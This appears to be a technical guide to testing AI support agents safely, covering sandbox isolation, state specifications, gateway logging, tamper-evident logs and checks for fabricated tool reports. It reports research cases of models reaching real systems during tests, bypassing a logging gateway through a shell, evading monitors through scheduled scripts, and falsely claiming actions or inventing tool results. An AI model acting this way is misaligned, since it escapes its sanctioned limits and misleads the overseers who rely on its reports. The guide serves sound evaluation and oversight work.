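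The tester should begin checking the shop's isolated copy by testing its outbound connections. Working from the machine that runs the agent's tools, the tester tries to reach services that should be blocked, such as a public website and the production payment service. The tester should also try a connection that ought to work, such as one to the test ledger, because a broken probe will make every connection look closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the company's testing partners to block all outside connections by default except to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck recommends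 logging every outbound connection the agent attempts.

The tester next lists every key, password and logged-in session that the agent or its tools can use, and checks which account each one opens, because a key called "test" may belong to the live account. Anthropic advises keeping keys outside the environment. Even a complete list won't cover credentials that the agent finds during the test. In one case that Search Engine Journal describes, Claude Mythos 5 used working access tokens that a local government's property map sends to browsers.

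The tester also has to confirm which endpoint, or network address, each tool reaches. A configuration file may specify the test payment service, but an older setting may override it. The tester can check this by refunding an unusual amount, such as 1.37 dollars, on their own order and then looking in both ledgers. The refund should appear once in the test ledger and not at all in production. The tool that sends email needs the same kind of check.

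Before the agent tries the task, a person or a script should complete it with the same tools. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way. In two of the three incidents in Anthropic's July account, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to real systems.

Anthropic also advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. This affects the test results as well as safety, because if such a claim is false and the agent goes online, the tester can't easily tell whether the agent ignored a limit or misunderstood its environment.

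### Writing the specification

An expected-state specification sets out, before the run, which records must change, which may change and which must not. For the refund on order 1042, it could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Order 1042 delivered, 86 dollars paid by card, no earlier refund |
| Boundary | Payment ledger, orders, customer records, support tickets, outgoing email |
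| Required | One refund of 86 dollars on order 1042, to the original card |
| Permitted | Closing the ticket, one internal note, one confirmation email to the customer |
| Forbidden | Any other change within the boundary, especially a second refund, a refund on another order or store credit |
| Before the refund | Confirm the customer's identity, look up order 1042, check for an earlier refund |

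The rows for changes translate into a simple test. Let $R$ be the multiset of required changes, $P$ the permitted ones and $E$ those that the tester finds by comparing the stored data before and after the run. Provided that the tester has observed every change within the boundary, the stored state meets the specification if

$$R \subseteq E \subseteq R \uplus P,$$

where $\uplus$ combines two multisets and keeps every copy. If the payment service never commits the refund, $R \subseteq E$ fails. If it commits the refund twice, $E \subseteq R \uplus P$ fails, because the right-hand side contains only one refund. A run in which the agent closes the ticket but sends no email passes. When $P$ is empty, the test becomes the exact match between approved and observed changes that Zhang and colleagues use.

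If the expected result leaves out changes that the rules permit, a test can fail an agent that acted correctly. Cao and colleagues describe an airline customer who wants to cancel a cheap ticket because of a family emergency. The airline's rules don't allow the agent to cancel the ticket, move the flight or add insurance, so it refuses all three. It then offers a new booking for 186 dollars, which the customer accepts. The task's written assertions only require the agent to leave the old reservation alone, but the benchmark also compares the whole database with the expected one, and any new booking would have made that comparison fail. The run counted as a success only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could make the booking.

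Some test cases should require no refund. If the customer's request falls outside the returns policy, $R$ is empty and every refund is forbidden. Without such cases, an agent that refunds everyone would do well. Im's one-bit write check can also express this expectation, but not the order, the amount or the number of refunds. A second person should check each specification against the returns policy, because a wrong specification will fail correct runs.

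### Drafting a specification from a recorded run

Writing all this by hand for hundreds of tasks is slow. Flynt (2026) proposes using GroundEval to draft it from a recorded run. This program scores agents against a contract, a machine-readable list of what the agent must check, which evidence it may use and which limits it must respect. An adapter, software written for the agent's framework, runs the agent as usual and records its tool calls, the results and the final answer. GroundEval then drafts a contract from this record.

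It then checks the draft for structural defects. For instance, a contract might require the agent to search for a document before saying that none exists, but list no places to search. Or it might define a staff role with no access to any system. A person reviews and corrects the draft, and from then on the program scores runs without an LLM judge. The contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of calls, so an agent can take a different route from the one in the recorded run. Testers can also reuse the contract when they change the model or the prompt.

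Flynt tested the scoring on 96 questions about an invented company with 72 staff and outside contacts, and nine systems including email, chat and a ticket tracker. One question was whether a certain page had been created in the company's internal wiki. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered no without having opened the page. GroundEval scored the answer 0, while two LLM judges scored it 0.9 and 0.85. The judges saw only the question and the agent's answer, not the trace or the correct answer, so the comparison shows how much the trace and the contract add, but not how a judge would do with the same information.

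The questions in this test concern what an agent read before it answered, not what it changed. A shop would have to add the required and forbidden changes to the ledger itself. Flynt also notes that GroundEval can't evaluate an agent without an adapter and can check only the calls that the adapter captures. If someone pastes the returns policy into the prompt, for example, the trace won't show the agent looking it up.

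The draft also reflects only what the agent did in the recorded run. If the agent issued the refund without checking for an earlier one, the draft will omit that check, and the reviewer has to notice the omission. This comes close to letting the agent set its own standard. Flynt recommends drafting from a representative batch of runs rather than a single successful one. It would also help if the reviewer listed the returns policy's required checks before seeing the draft. Once the contract is fixed, the same trace always gets the same score, even if the contract is wrong.

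### When the final state is right but the procedure is not

The last row of the refund specification covers steps that may not show in the final state. For example, the agent might refund 86 dollars without looking up the order, because the customer said what she had paid and when the parcel arrived. If she told the truth, the ledger will still be correct.

Rabinovich and colleagues call such a case a near-miss or latent failure. In one of their examples, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says he booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without checking the booking date. To find these cases, the researchers used an existing program that turns a written policy into guard code, a short check for each tool that changes data. The guard code for a cancellation looks up the booking date. For every cancellation in a trace, the method replays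 the guard code and searches the earlier tool results for that date. If any of them contains the date, the cancellation counts as informed. If none does and the final database is correct, the run is a near-miss.

Six models each did 200 runs of the airline tasks in a corrected version of tau2-bench. Near-misses made up between 8% (Qwen2.5-72b) and 17% (GPT5-chat) of the runs in which the agent tried to change data. Those runs include failed ones, so the share among successful runs with a write must be higher. Agents skipped the flight status check most often. The researchers had added a lookup tool for that check, one of two that were missing.

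A language model wrote both the guard code and the code that searches the traces, but no LLM judge decided these cases. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand to test the search. Claude Sonnet 4's code agreed with every label. GPT-5.1-Codex's code also found every near-miss, but most of its detections were false alarms. The complete agreement is based on only about 28 near-misses, and the researchers used the same runs to choose the better code. The method can also show only that the agent had the date, not that it used it.

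Cao and colleagues set a broader standard and found much higher rates. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, with four attempts at each task. They then checked whether the agent in each successful run had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They call a run that reaches the right result but fails any of these six checks a corrupt success. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. For Mistral-Large-3 in retail, the success rate fell from 68% to 16% once corrupt successes no longer counted.

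In one airline run, a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation. GPT-5 looks up her profile, which lists a regular membership, but then hands the case to a human colleague and describes her as a Gold member in the note. The database hasn't changed, so the benchmark counts the run as a success, but the colleague may now pay compensation that the airline doesn't owe.

An LLM judge, GPT-5, produced the 27–78% figure. GPT-5 was also one of the agents under test and had the lowest share of corrupt successes, so it may have been lenient towards its own runs. Unlike most of the judges that Advani and Im tested, it received the policy, the expected answer and the whole transcript. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 124 (95%), so the judge raised few false alarms there, but the check did not measure how many violations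 it missed. The total also gives all violations equal weight, so a wrong statement about baggage allowances counts as much as a forbidden cancellation.

The two sets of rates don't conflict. Rabinovich and colleagues looked for one kind of omission before a write, while Cao and colleagues also counted false or incomplete statements to the customer, and they tested mostly different models. Rabinovich and colleagues' narrower method is easier to apply to a refund test, because the required lookups are tool calls that a program can find in a log. A gateway could even block the refund until the agent has made them. The specification should name the information the agent needs rather than a particular tool, since an agent that finds the purchase date in the customer's order history has no reason to look up the order again.

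A tester can also make skipped checks visible in the ledger by writing test cases in pairs. In both cases, the customer says her parcel arrived last week. In the first, the order record confirms this. In the second, it shows that the parcel arrived four months ago, well outside the returns period. An agent that relies on her word will issue both refunds, and the second will appear in the ledger as a forbidden change.

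## Logging tool calls at a gateway

The ledger can show that the agent refunded 86 dollars, but not whether it looked up the order first or how many times it sent the request. A log of the tool calls can show both. The tester keeps this log out of the agent's control by recording it at a tool gateway between the agent harness and the tools. The gateway receives the harness's requests in place of the tool's server and forwards them to that server as the harness would.

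### One refund, step by step

Suppose the agent asks for a refund of 86 dollars on order 1042, and the harness sends the request to the gateway. Since the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a request sent over the web must name the method and the tool in its headers, here `tools/call` and `issue_refund`. According to Model Context Protocol, this lets a gateway route a call without reading its body. To log the order number and the amount, however, the gateway has to read the body. Servers also reject requests whose headers and body don't match, so a client can't get a refund accepted by labeling it as a lookup.

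The gateway then gives the call its own identifier and writes the request to the log before forwarding it. If it waited for the reply to log the request, a crash in the meantime could leave a refund in the ledger but not in the log.

Next, the gateway classifies the call as a read or a write. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes simple rules for this. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare that it only reads data, and the gateway in the paper treats any tool without this declaration as a writing tool. For ordinary web requests, GET and HEAD are reads and everything else is a write, except for a few searches that products send as POST. For commands to Amazon's cloud platform, a verb such as "describe", "list" or "get" marks a read. The first rule fails if a tool's declaration is false, and under the Model Context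 Protocol, clients must not trust these declarations unless they trust the server. The shop has only a few tools, so its tester can classify them by hand.

The gateway forwards the refund request, records the reply exactly as it arrives, and returns it to the harness. If no reply arrives within the gateway's own time limit, the log should show that the gateway stopped waiting, because the tool may still carry out the refund.

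A gateway can record only what passes through it. Suppose the refund tool receives a 202 from the payment service and returns "success" to the agent. A gateway between the agent and the tool would record only "success". A second gateway, between the tool and the payment service, would record the 202.

### Logging inside the agent, at the gateway and at the tool

A log inside the agent program can include things that never reach a gateway. The testing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) saves the complete context before each model call, the request to the model's provider, and every tool definition and tool call. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) wraps the agent program's functions so that each writes one log entry when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. It also saves the model's written reasoning where the program can extract it.

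However, this kind of log depends on the program under test. Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that agent programs vary and may have been misconfigured or altered. A wrapper can also miss what happens inside the function it wraps. If the network library that `issue_refund` uses repeats a request after a timeout, the wrapper records one call and the gateway records two.

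A log at the tool's own server includes every request that arrives, even one that bypassed the gateway, and can show how the tool handled it. But the shop can add logging only to servers that it runs, and the log may not show which agent sent a request. It also has no entry for requests lost on the way to the server.

These differences can help explain a failure. In the double refund, the agent program and the gateway both record a timeout for the first call. If the tool's server has an entry for that call, the request arrived and the first attempt may have moved money.

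### What to record

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which test run does this call belong to? |
| Call identifier, and any earlier call it repeats | Is this a new request or a retry? |
| Agent or sub-agent, and its delegation | Which agent sent the request, and on whose behalf? |
| Tool name, and read or write | What kind of action did the agent request? |
| Full arguments | Which order, what amount, which idempotency key? |
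| Raw response | What did the tool reply? |
| Returned response | What did the gateway pass to the harness? |
| Times sent and received | Had the reply arrived when the agent claimed success? |
| Model and tool versions | Which software produced this behaviour? |

The tester can't rely on the protocol for the identifiers. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed session identifiers in July, and a client that loses a reply must now resend the request under a new request identifier. The two calls in the double refund would look unrelated. A gateway can mark the second as a possible retry if its run, tool, order and amount match those of a call that got no reply. This is only a guess, because a customer who received two broken mugs might be owed two equal refunds.

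Some repeated calls are a normal part of the protocol. A tool can reply that it needs more input, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the call is for a refund, a tester who only counts calls would see two refund requests. The tester can identify the reason for the repeat from the raw responses, where the result type is "input_required" for the first call and "complete" for the second.

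Version fields need similar care. A server should state its name and version with every result, but the Model Context Protocol's developer reference describes this information as self-reported and unverified. The tester can also save a hash, a short fingerprint, of the tool's definition. The hash changes when someone edits the tool's description, but not when someone edits only the code behind it. The gateway has no access to the model, so the harness must supply the model's version. Hagar records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider returned, because a provider can change the model behind a name.

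Mishra and Sharad separate what the gateway itself observes or authenticates, such as the time and the user's identity, from the information the agent program sends it. If the two conflict, the gateway's value takes precedence and the log can record the conflict.

For the second call in the double refund, a constructed entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "run_id": "run-214",
  "call_id": "gw-0008",
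  "possible_retry_of": "gw-0007",
  "agent": "refund-subagent",
  "delegation_id": "d-52",
  "parent_delegation_id": "d-51",
  "model": "support-model-4",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "tool_version": "3.2",
  "class": "write",
  "arguments": {"order": 1042, "amount": 86.00, "idempotency_key": "k-9b1"},
  "request_received": "10:02:31.204",
  "request_forwarded": "10:02:31.206",
  "reply_received": "10:02:31.871",
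  "reply_returned": "10:02:31.873",
  "raw_response": "Refund r-778 processed",
  "returned_response": "Refund r-778 processed"
}
```

If entry gw-0007 contains a different idempotency key, the tester should expect two refunds in the ledger.

### The raw response and the version shown to the model

The last two fields are identical here, but they often differ. The gateway that Sadon and colleagues built cuts any tool result longer than 32,000 characters and adds a notice asking the model to narrow its query or read page by page. Suppose a customer's order history runs to 40,000 characters and mentions an earlier refund near the end. The agent sees only the first part and issues a second refund. A tester who had only the raw response would conclude that the agent had ignored the earlier refund, while one who had only the shortened version would think the tool had never returned it. A tester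 who has both can see that the gateway cut the mention of the refund and that the agent didn't ask for the rest.

Sadon and colleagues also use the version that the model received to check whether it had read planted text. In one task, they planted Slack messages falsely saying that a solved support ticket had been reopened. Sixteen of 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Each piece of planted text contains a unique string, so the gateway can detect whether the model received it. This distinguishes models that read and rejected the messages from models that never saw them.

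The model may see something different from the returned response, because the harness can shorten or reformat it. Only a log inside the agent program, like Hagar's, captures the final text. AlSayyad and colleagues keep only summaries of each function's arguments and results, which are not detailed enough to settle a dispute about what a tool returned. Testers who inject faults by altering replies at the gateway also need to log both the original and the altered reply.

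### Tracing a call to the person behind it

Mishra and Sharad, of the log-analysis company Splunk, designed a log for agents that work for many people and start sub-agents. They define a delegation as a lasting permission that a user or service gives to an agent. One delegation can lead to calls in several systems, and calls made under different delegations can overlap in time.

In one example, an agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, all within a short time. Grouping these five calls by time gives one task, by tool gives two, and by trace identifier gives five, and nothing in an ordinary log shows which grouping is right.

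They also prove this in general. Let $E$ be the set of calls, $C$ the links showing which call led to which, $a$ the recorded details of each call, $D$ the set of delegations, and $R \subseteq D \times E$ the true assignment of calls to delegations. An ordinary log is the output of a function

$$F(E, C, a, D, R) = (E, C, a).$$

Because $R$ does not appear on the right, two different assignments can produce the same log. The proof is sound but assumes that the log has no field for delegations, so how much it matters in practice depends on whether an existing identifier could replace that field. Mishra and Sharad argue that a session identifier couldn't, because sub-agents and retries open new sessions that nothing links to the original. A run identifier is enough, though, for a test with a single agent and one run at a time.

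In their design, the gateway issues an identifier for each delegation and ties it to the authenticated user. A sub-agent's delegation also carries the identifier of its parent. Everything done under delegation $d$ is then

$$E(d) = \{e \in E : \text{del}(e) = d \ \text{or}\ \text{del}(e)\ \text{descends from}\ d\},$$

where $\text{del}(e)$ is the delegation recorded for call $e$. In the sample entry, the refund sub-agent works under d-52, whose parent is the support agent's delegation, d-51. A search for d-51 and its descendants finds the refund even though the support agent didn't send it. When a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records it as unbound. When one delegation appears with two different users, the log flags a possible forgery. The log doesn't show whether the user wanted the action. If instructions hidden in a customer's email trick the agent into issuing a refund,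 the refund still appears under the user's delegation.

To evaluate the design, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three kinds of work. They tried to recover the delegations from ordinary logs and measured recall, the share of a delegation's calls that a method groups together. The medians below come with the 5th percentile in brackets:

| Method | Parallel reads | Work split among sub-agents | Many retries |
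|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifiers | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.50) | 0.04 (0.03) |
| Time windows | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) | 1 (0.68) |
| Both, plus user, agent and tool | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

The paper's text attributes the 0.79 to the combined method, which contradicts its results table. More importantly, recall doesn't penalise a method for including calls that belong in other groups. Putting every call into one group would give a recall of 1, so the bottom row doesn't show that the combined method works well.

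The new design is guaranteed to score 1 because the gateway that issues the identifiers also supplies the correct answers. The score covers only calls that pass through the gateway, which the simulation set at 80% of all calls. The experiment therefore shows how badly trace identifiers can perform under conditions chosen to strain them, but it does not independently test the new design. Mishra and Sharad also estimate that an investigator needs one to three steps to answer a typical question with their log and six to 14 with ordinary logs. This benefit seems plausible, although they defined and counted the steps themselves.

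### Current standards

The Model Context Protocol specifies how clients send tool calls to servers, but it doesn't provide an independent log of those calls. Its July 2026 revision deprecated the feature that servers use to send log messages to clients, though the feature will work for at least another twelve months. New servers should write logs to their error output or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording activity across programs. The revision also documents standard names (`traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`) for passing trace information with a request. If the refund tool forwards this information, the gateway and the payment service can record the same trace identifier even though different companies wrote them.

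OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists attributes such as the method name and protocol version, with a notice that they have moved to a separate repository for generative AI. The old list still includes a session identifier and the methods `initialize` and `ping`, all of which the protocol has since dropped. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, says the new repository is still in development and warns that moving data between products will not be automatic. A tester who uses these conventions should record which version the log follows.

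Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) notes that the arguments of tool calls have a different structure every time, which makes them hard to fit into a fixed set of fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes recording message content opt-in, including the arguments and results of tool calls. Without that content, a log could show that the agent called `issue_refund` but not that it asked for 68 dollars instead of 86.

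### Privacy, retention and delay

Leaving content out by default makes sense because arguments and responses can contain names, addresses, card details and passwords. Mishra and Sharad's log omits content, and they let each organisation decide whether to store it separately. A refund test needs the amounts, so the shop could keep identifiers and times in the main log and put the content in a second log that fewer people can open.

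The gateway should remove access keys before it saves anything. It can replace each card number with a keyed hash, a code computed from the number and a secret. The same card always produces the same code, so the tester can still check that the refund went to the original card. An ordinary hash would be too weak because someone could hash every possible card number and look for a match. The log should mark every replacement, since the saved response is no longer exactly what the tool sent. When the test runs on an isolated copy with invented customers, the access keys are the main concern.

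The tester needs the content until they have compared it with the ledger and resolved any discrepancies. This can take days for refunds, because the payment service may reject a refund late. After that, the shop can delete the content and keep the remaining fields to compare later versions of the agent.

Mishra and Sharad measured the overhead of their design in a small deployment with about 70,000 recorded events. Each entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes. The added processing took 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, and they expect it to take longer at production scale. These figures exclude storing full responses, so the shop should time its own gateway. A slow gateway could cause timeouts that the tester might wrongly blame on the agent or the payment service.

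The tester also has to decide what happens when logging fails. AlSayyad and colleagues let the agent continue, which makes sense for a live service. In a test, it is safer for the gateway to refuse any write it can't log, because otherwise the ledger may contain a refund that nobody can trace.

### A gateway that blocks every write

Sadon and colleagues used a gateway to block every write in their benchmark, which runs on Era, a product from Eon that generates an invented company and simulates its business software, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. Nineteen models each did 41 tasks three times. The gateway passed on every read and usually answered writes with an error message stating that the environment was read-only and nothing had changed. In a few tasks, it instead replied as the real product would after a successful write, to test whether models behave the same when nothing tells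 them that writes are blocked.

The gateway kept the full content of each write it blocked, and the researchers graded the write as if it had succeeded. If an agent tried to send a customer a confidential risk score, the run counted as a disclosure even though the customer received nothing. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one and made the final decision.

Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. Rates ranged from 22% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to 55% for Kimi K3. False claims were the most common violation, occurring in 290 runs. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic. The gateway rejected the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date. Agents made these claims after an unusually clear error message, so an ambiguous reply can't explain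 them. Checking the stored data would not have exposed them, because the gateway kept the data the same in every run.

The order of events matters in grading such claims. An agent can send an update and a message announcing it in the same turn, before the refusal arrives. Sadon and colleagues don't count this message as a false claim, because the agent couldn't yet know that the update would fail. They do count a message announcing an update that the agent never attempted. A tester who cares about what the customer heard might count both, since the message is false either way. Sadon and colleagues settled this and other grading rules after seeing a first version of the results. The new rules reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%.

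Blocking writes makes it safe to test requests that would be dangerous in a live system, such as deleting records that the company must keep. Every run also starts and ends with the same data, so the answers computed in advance remain correct. An agent can avoid violations by doing very little. Amazon's Nova Pro had a violation rate of 23%, close to the best, but did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra.

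A blocked write shows what the agent attempted, but not whether the attempt would have worked, because the request never reaches the product's own checks, which might have rejected it. Nothing commits, so this method can't produce a double refund, a late rejection or an unexpected change by a database trigger. After reading an error message that says the environment is read-only, the agent may also abandon later steps it would have attempted in a working system.

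Simulated success avoids that problem, but reads still go to the unchanged data, so an agent that looks up a refund it has just issued finds nothing. The gateway has acknowledged a write that was never committed. A careful agent may retry or report a fault and a careless one may carry on, but any later step that needs the refund record will fail in either case. The shop could therefore block writes to find dangerous attempts and false claims after a refusal, but it has to let writes through in its isolated copy to test retries and commits.

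## Checking that the log is complete and unaltered

Before relying on a gateway log, the tester has to rule out three problems. The log may be incomplete because a refund request reached the payment service without passing through the gateway. Someone may have changed or deleted an entry after the gateway wrote it. The agent's report may also refer to a call that never took place, even if the log is sound.

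### Actions that bypass the gateway

Suppose the shop gives its support agent a shell to run small scripts on spreadsheets. If `issue_refund` keeps timing out, the agent could use the shell to send a request directly to the payment service. If the harness runs shell commands itself, the gateway log won't record that request. If shell commands pass through the gateway, the log shows that the agent ran a script, but not that the script issued a refund. A browser creates the same gap, because the agent can open the payment service's website and click "Refund".

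*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a gateway that signs its log entries. Maxwell notes that the log is complete only if the agent has no shell or built-in web tool outside the gateway. The shop can close part of this gap by giving the payment service's password only to the refund tool and blocking direct connections from the agent's machine. To find out whether any gap remains, the tester needs a record from another source, such as the operating system, because a program can't start another program, open a file or connect to a network without going through the system's core, the kernel.

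### Watching the operating system with AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor on this principle. It uses eBPF, a technology that lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the kernel and report events as they happen. The agent's own code stays unchanged. AgentSight works in five steps:

1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic. It copies the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the model's replies after decryption.
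2. Another eBPF program records system events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection.
3. AgentSight builds a family tree of processes (running programs) that starts with the agent, and discards events from processes outside the tree.
4. It links model replies to system events with three clues. The process should descend from the agent, the event should follow the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a filename, web address or command from the reply should reappear in the event.
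5. A second language model reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

At the shop, AgentSight would record the agent's shell starting a program that connects to the payment service. If the gateway log has no refund request at that time, the tester has found a bypass.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a coding agent that followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model recognised the attack. Zheng and colleagues present two more case studies but don't measure how many actions AgentSight misses or links to the wrong reply.

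The monitor slows agents only slightly. Zheng and colleagues ran three programming tasks three times each with and without it, and the tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing tool, reports slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on similar tasks. Agents' running times vary even without a monitor, so the individual percentages mean less than the fact that all six are below 5%.

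Bao and colleagues also describe an action that AgentSight can't trace. An agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later starts the script, but the scheduler doesn't descend from the agent, so AgentSight discards the event. The delay is also far longer than half a second. A support agent could schedule a refund for midnight in the same way. AgentLoupe instead labels every file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs the file. In a test, this linked the delayed script to the original model exchange. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how often its labels spread too far or get lost.

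Both tools record only what happens on the machine they run on, so they can record a connection to the payment service but not what the service did with the request. If the agent uses a browser hosted by another company, most of its activity happens on a machine the tester can't monitor.

### Comparing counts from two sources

A simpler check is to compare the number of refund requests in two independent logs, the gateway's and the payment service's log of incoming requests. The tester does this in the isolated copy, where only the agent issues refunds. If the gateway forwarded 200 requests and the payment service received 203, at least three have no matching gateway entry. The agent may have bypassed the gateway, or the refund tool may have repeated some requests after a timeout.

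Equal totals can hide a gap. Suppose the agent sends three refund requests through the shell, and three others pass through the gateway but get lost on the way. Both logs then contain 200 requests. The tester should therefore match individual requests, which is easiest if the gateway attaches its call identifier and the refund tool passes it on. A repeated identifier then suggests a retry by the tool, and a missing one suggests a bypass. If $G$ is the set of requests in the gateway log and $S$ the set in the payment service's log, then

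$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|} = \frac{197}{200} = 98.5\%.$$

The requests in $S$ but not in $G$ bypassed the gateway, and those in $G$ but not in $S$ never arrived.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the log, in both directions, with a record that every relevant action must reach and that the agent doesn't write. Two logs from the agent's own program could easily omit the same event. A firewall log can provide another check. If the agent's machine should never contact the payment service directly, the firewall log should show no such connections, and even one reveals a gap.

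Comparing the logs cannot reveal an action that is missing from both. For example, if the agent grants store credit through a service whose log nobody examines, refund coverage can still be 100%. An entry can also have too little detail to reconstruct the action, so *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures record fidelity (whether the detail is sufficient) separately from coverage.

How much a gap in the logs matters depends on the claim. Zhao constructs an example in which a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The mail gateway's log contains an email to a press address, but the approval server's log has no approval for it. If the approval server's log is complete, this one email refutes the claim even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the logs cover every relevant email and that each one had an approval.

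### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A complete log is still unreliable if someone can alter it. The spoofed tool calls mentioned earlier come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and a researcher from Redwood Research found small-scale falsification by OpenAI agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined.

Most protection against alteration starts with a hash, the kind of fingerprint the gateway can save for a tool's definition. Changing 86 dollars to 68 in an entry produces a completely different hash. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. But a hash stored next to its entry gives little protection, because anyone who edits the entry can also replace the hash.

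*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that links its entries in a chain. The hash of each entry $e_i$ also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}), \qquad h_0 = \text{GENESIS},$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of text and GENESIS is a fixed starting value. If someone deletes entry gw-0008, the second call in the double refund, the hash in gw-0009 no longer fits the entry before it. A program can recompute the chain from the beginning and report the first mismatch.

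Someone who controls the whole file can still delete gw-0008 and recompute every later hash. They can also remove the last few entries, since a shorter chain is still valid. To make these changes detectable, a person or company outside the shop can save the latest hash at regular intervals. If someone later alters or removes entries covered by that hash, the chain will no longer contain it.

Signatures also protect entries, because only someone with a secret key can produce a valid one. With HMAC, the same key creates and checks signatures, so anyone who can check an entry can also forge one. Public-key methods such as Ed25519 use a private key to sign and a public key to check, which suits a log that outsiders will audit. The shop can also use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions, though its reliability depends on the people and software that enforce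 it.

An intruder who steals a signing key can sign false entries. *VCT* (2026) describes an early remedy by Schneier and Kelsey, who combined a hash chain with keys that change over time. In their scheme, an attacker who takes over the logging machine still can't alter or delete older entries without detection.

None of these methods reveals an entry that the gateway never wrote. A chain of 199 entries passes them all even if there should have been 200. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) has the same limit. It groups entries into linked batches, so a missing batch breaks the chain, but the log alone can't reveal an event missing from within a batch. The paper suggests running the gateway in protected hardware that lets an outsider verify that the gateway's program is unmodified, which would make omissions harder but wouldn't rule them out. The tester therefore needs the coverage check as well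 as the hash chain.

### Reports of calls that never ran

With a complete and unaltered log, the tester can check whether the agent's report refers to real calls. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often agents invent them. Thirteen models worked with simulated tools, such as calendars and weather services. A run counted as fabricated tool use if the agent received no tool output but its answer still asserted a result or action that depended on a tool. These are six of the models:

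| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with fabricated tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |

The rates are lower bounds, because the program that classified the runs missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged. All the models are also well behind current ones.

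The harness caused much of the fabrication. Models called a tool by writing a line that began with "Action" and ended the run with a line that began with "Final Answer". The harness didn't stop the model after an action, so a model could write both lines at once. When that happened, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. This occurred in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% when it used native function calling, an interface that handles tool calls separately from ordinary text.

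A run like this can easily mislead someone who reads only the transcript, which contains what looks like a tool call. The gateway log has no entry because the harness never sent the request. A tester who finds many such cases should examine the harness before blaming the model. Gurram suggests making the model stop after each action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't carried out.

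The simulated tools don't seem to explain the fabrication. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of 80 tasks, the rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

### Checking reports against signed receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a way to catch invented calls automatically. When the model requests a refund, the harness carries out the call and creates a receipt. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, hashes of the arguments and the reply, the number of results, and key facts from the reply, such as the amount. The harness signs the receipt with an HMAC key that the model never sees, stores the signed receipt, and gives the model the reply and the receipt's identifier.

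The model then writes its answer and tags each claim with the receipt that supports it. A program looks up the receipts, checks their signatures and compares their contents with the claims. This detects invented calls, where the cited receipt doesn't exist, and misreported ones, such as a refund reported as 68 dollars when the receipt shows 86.

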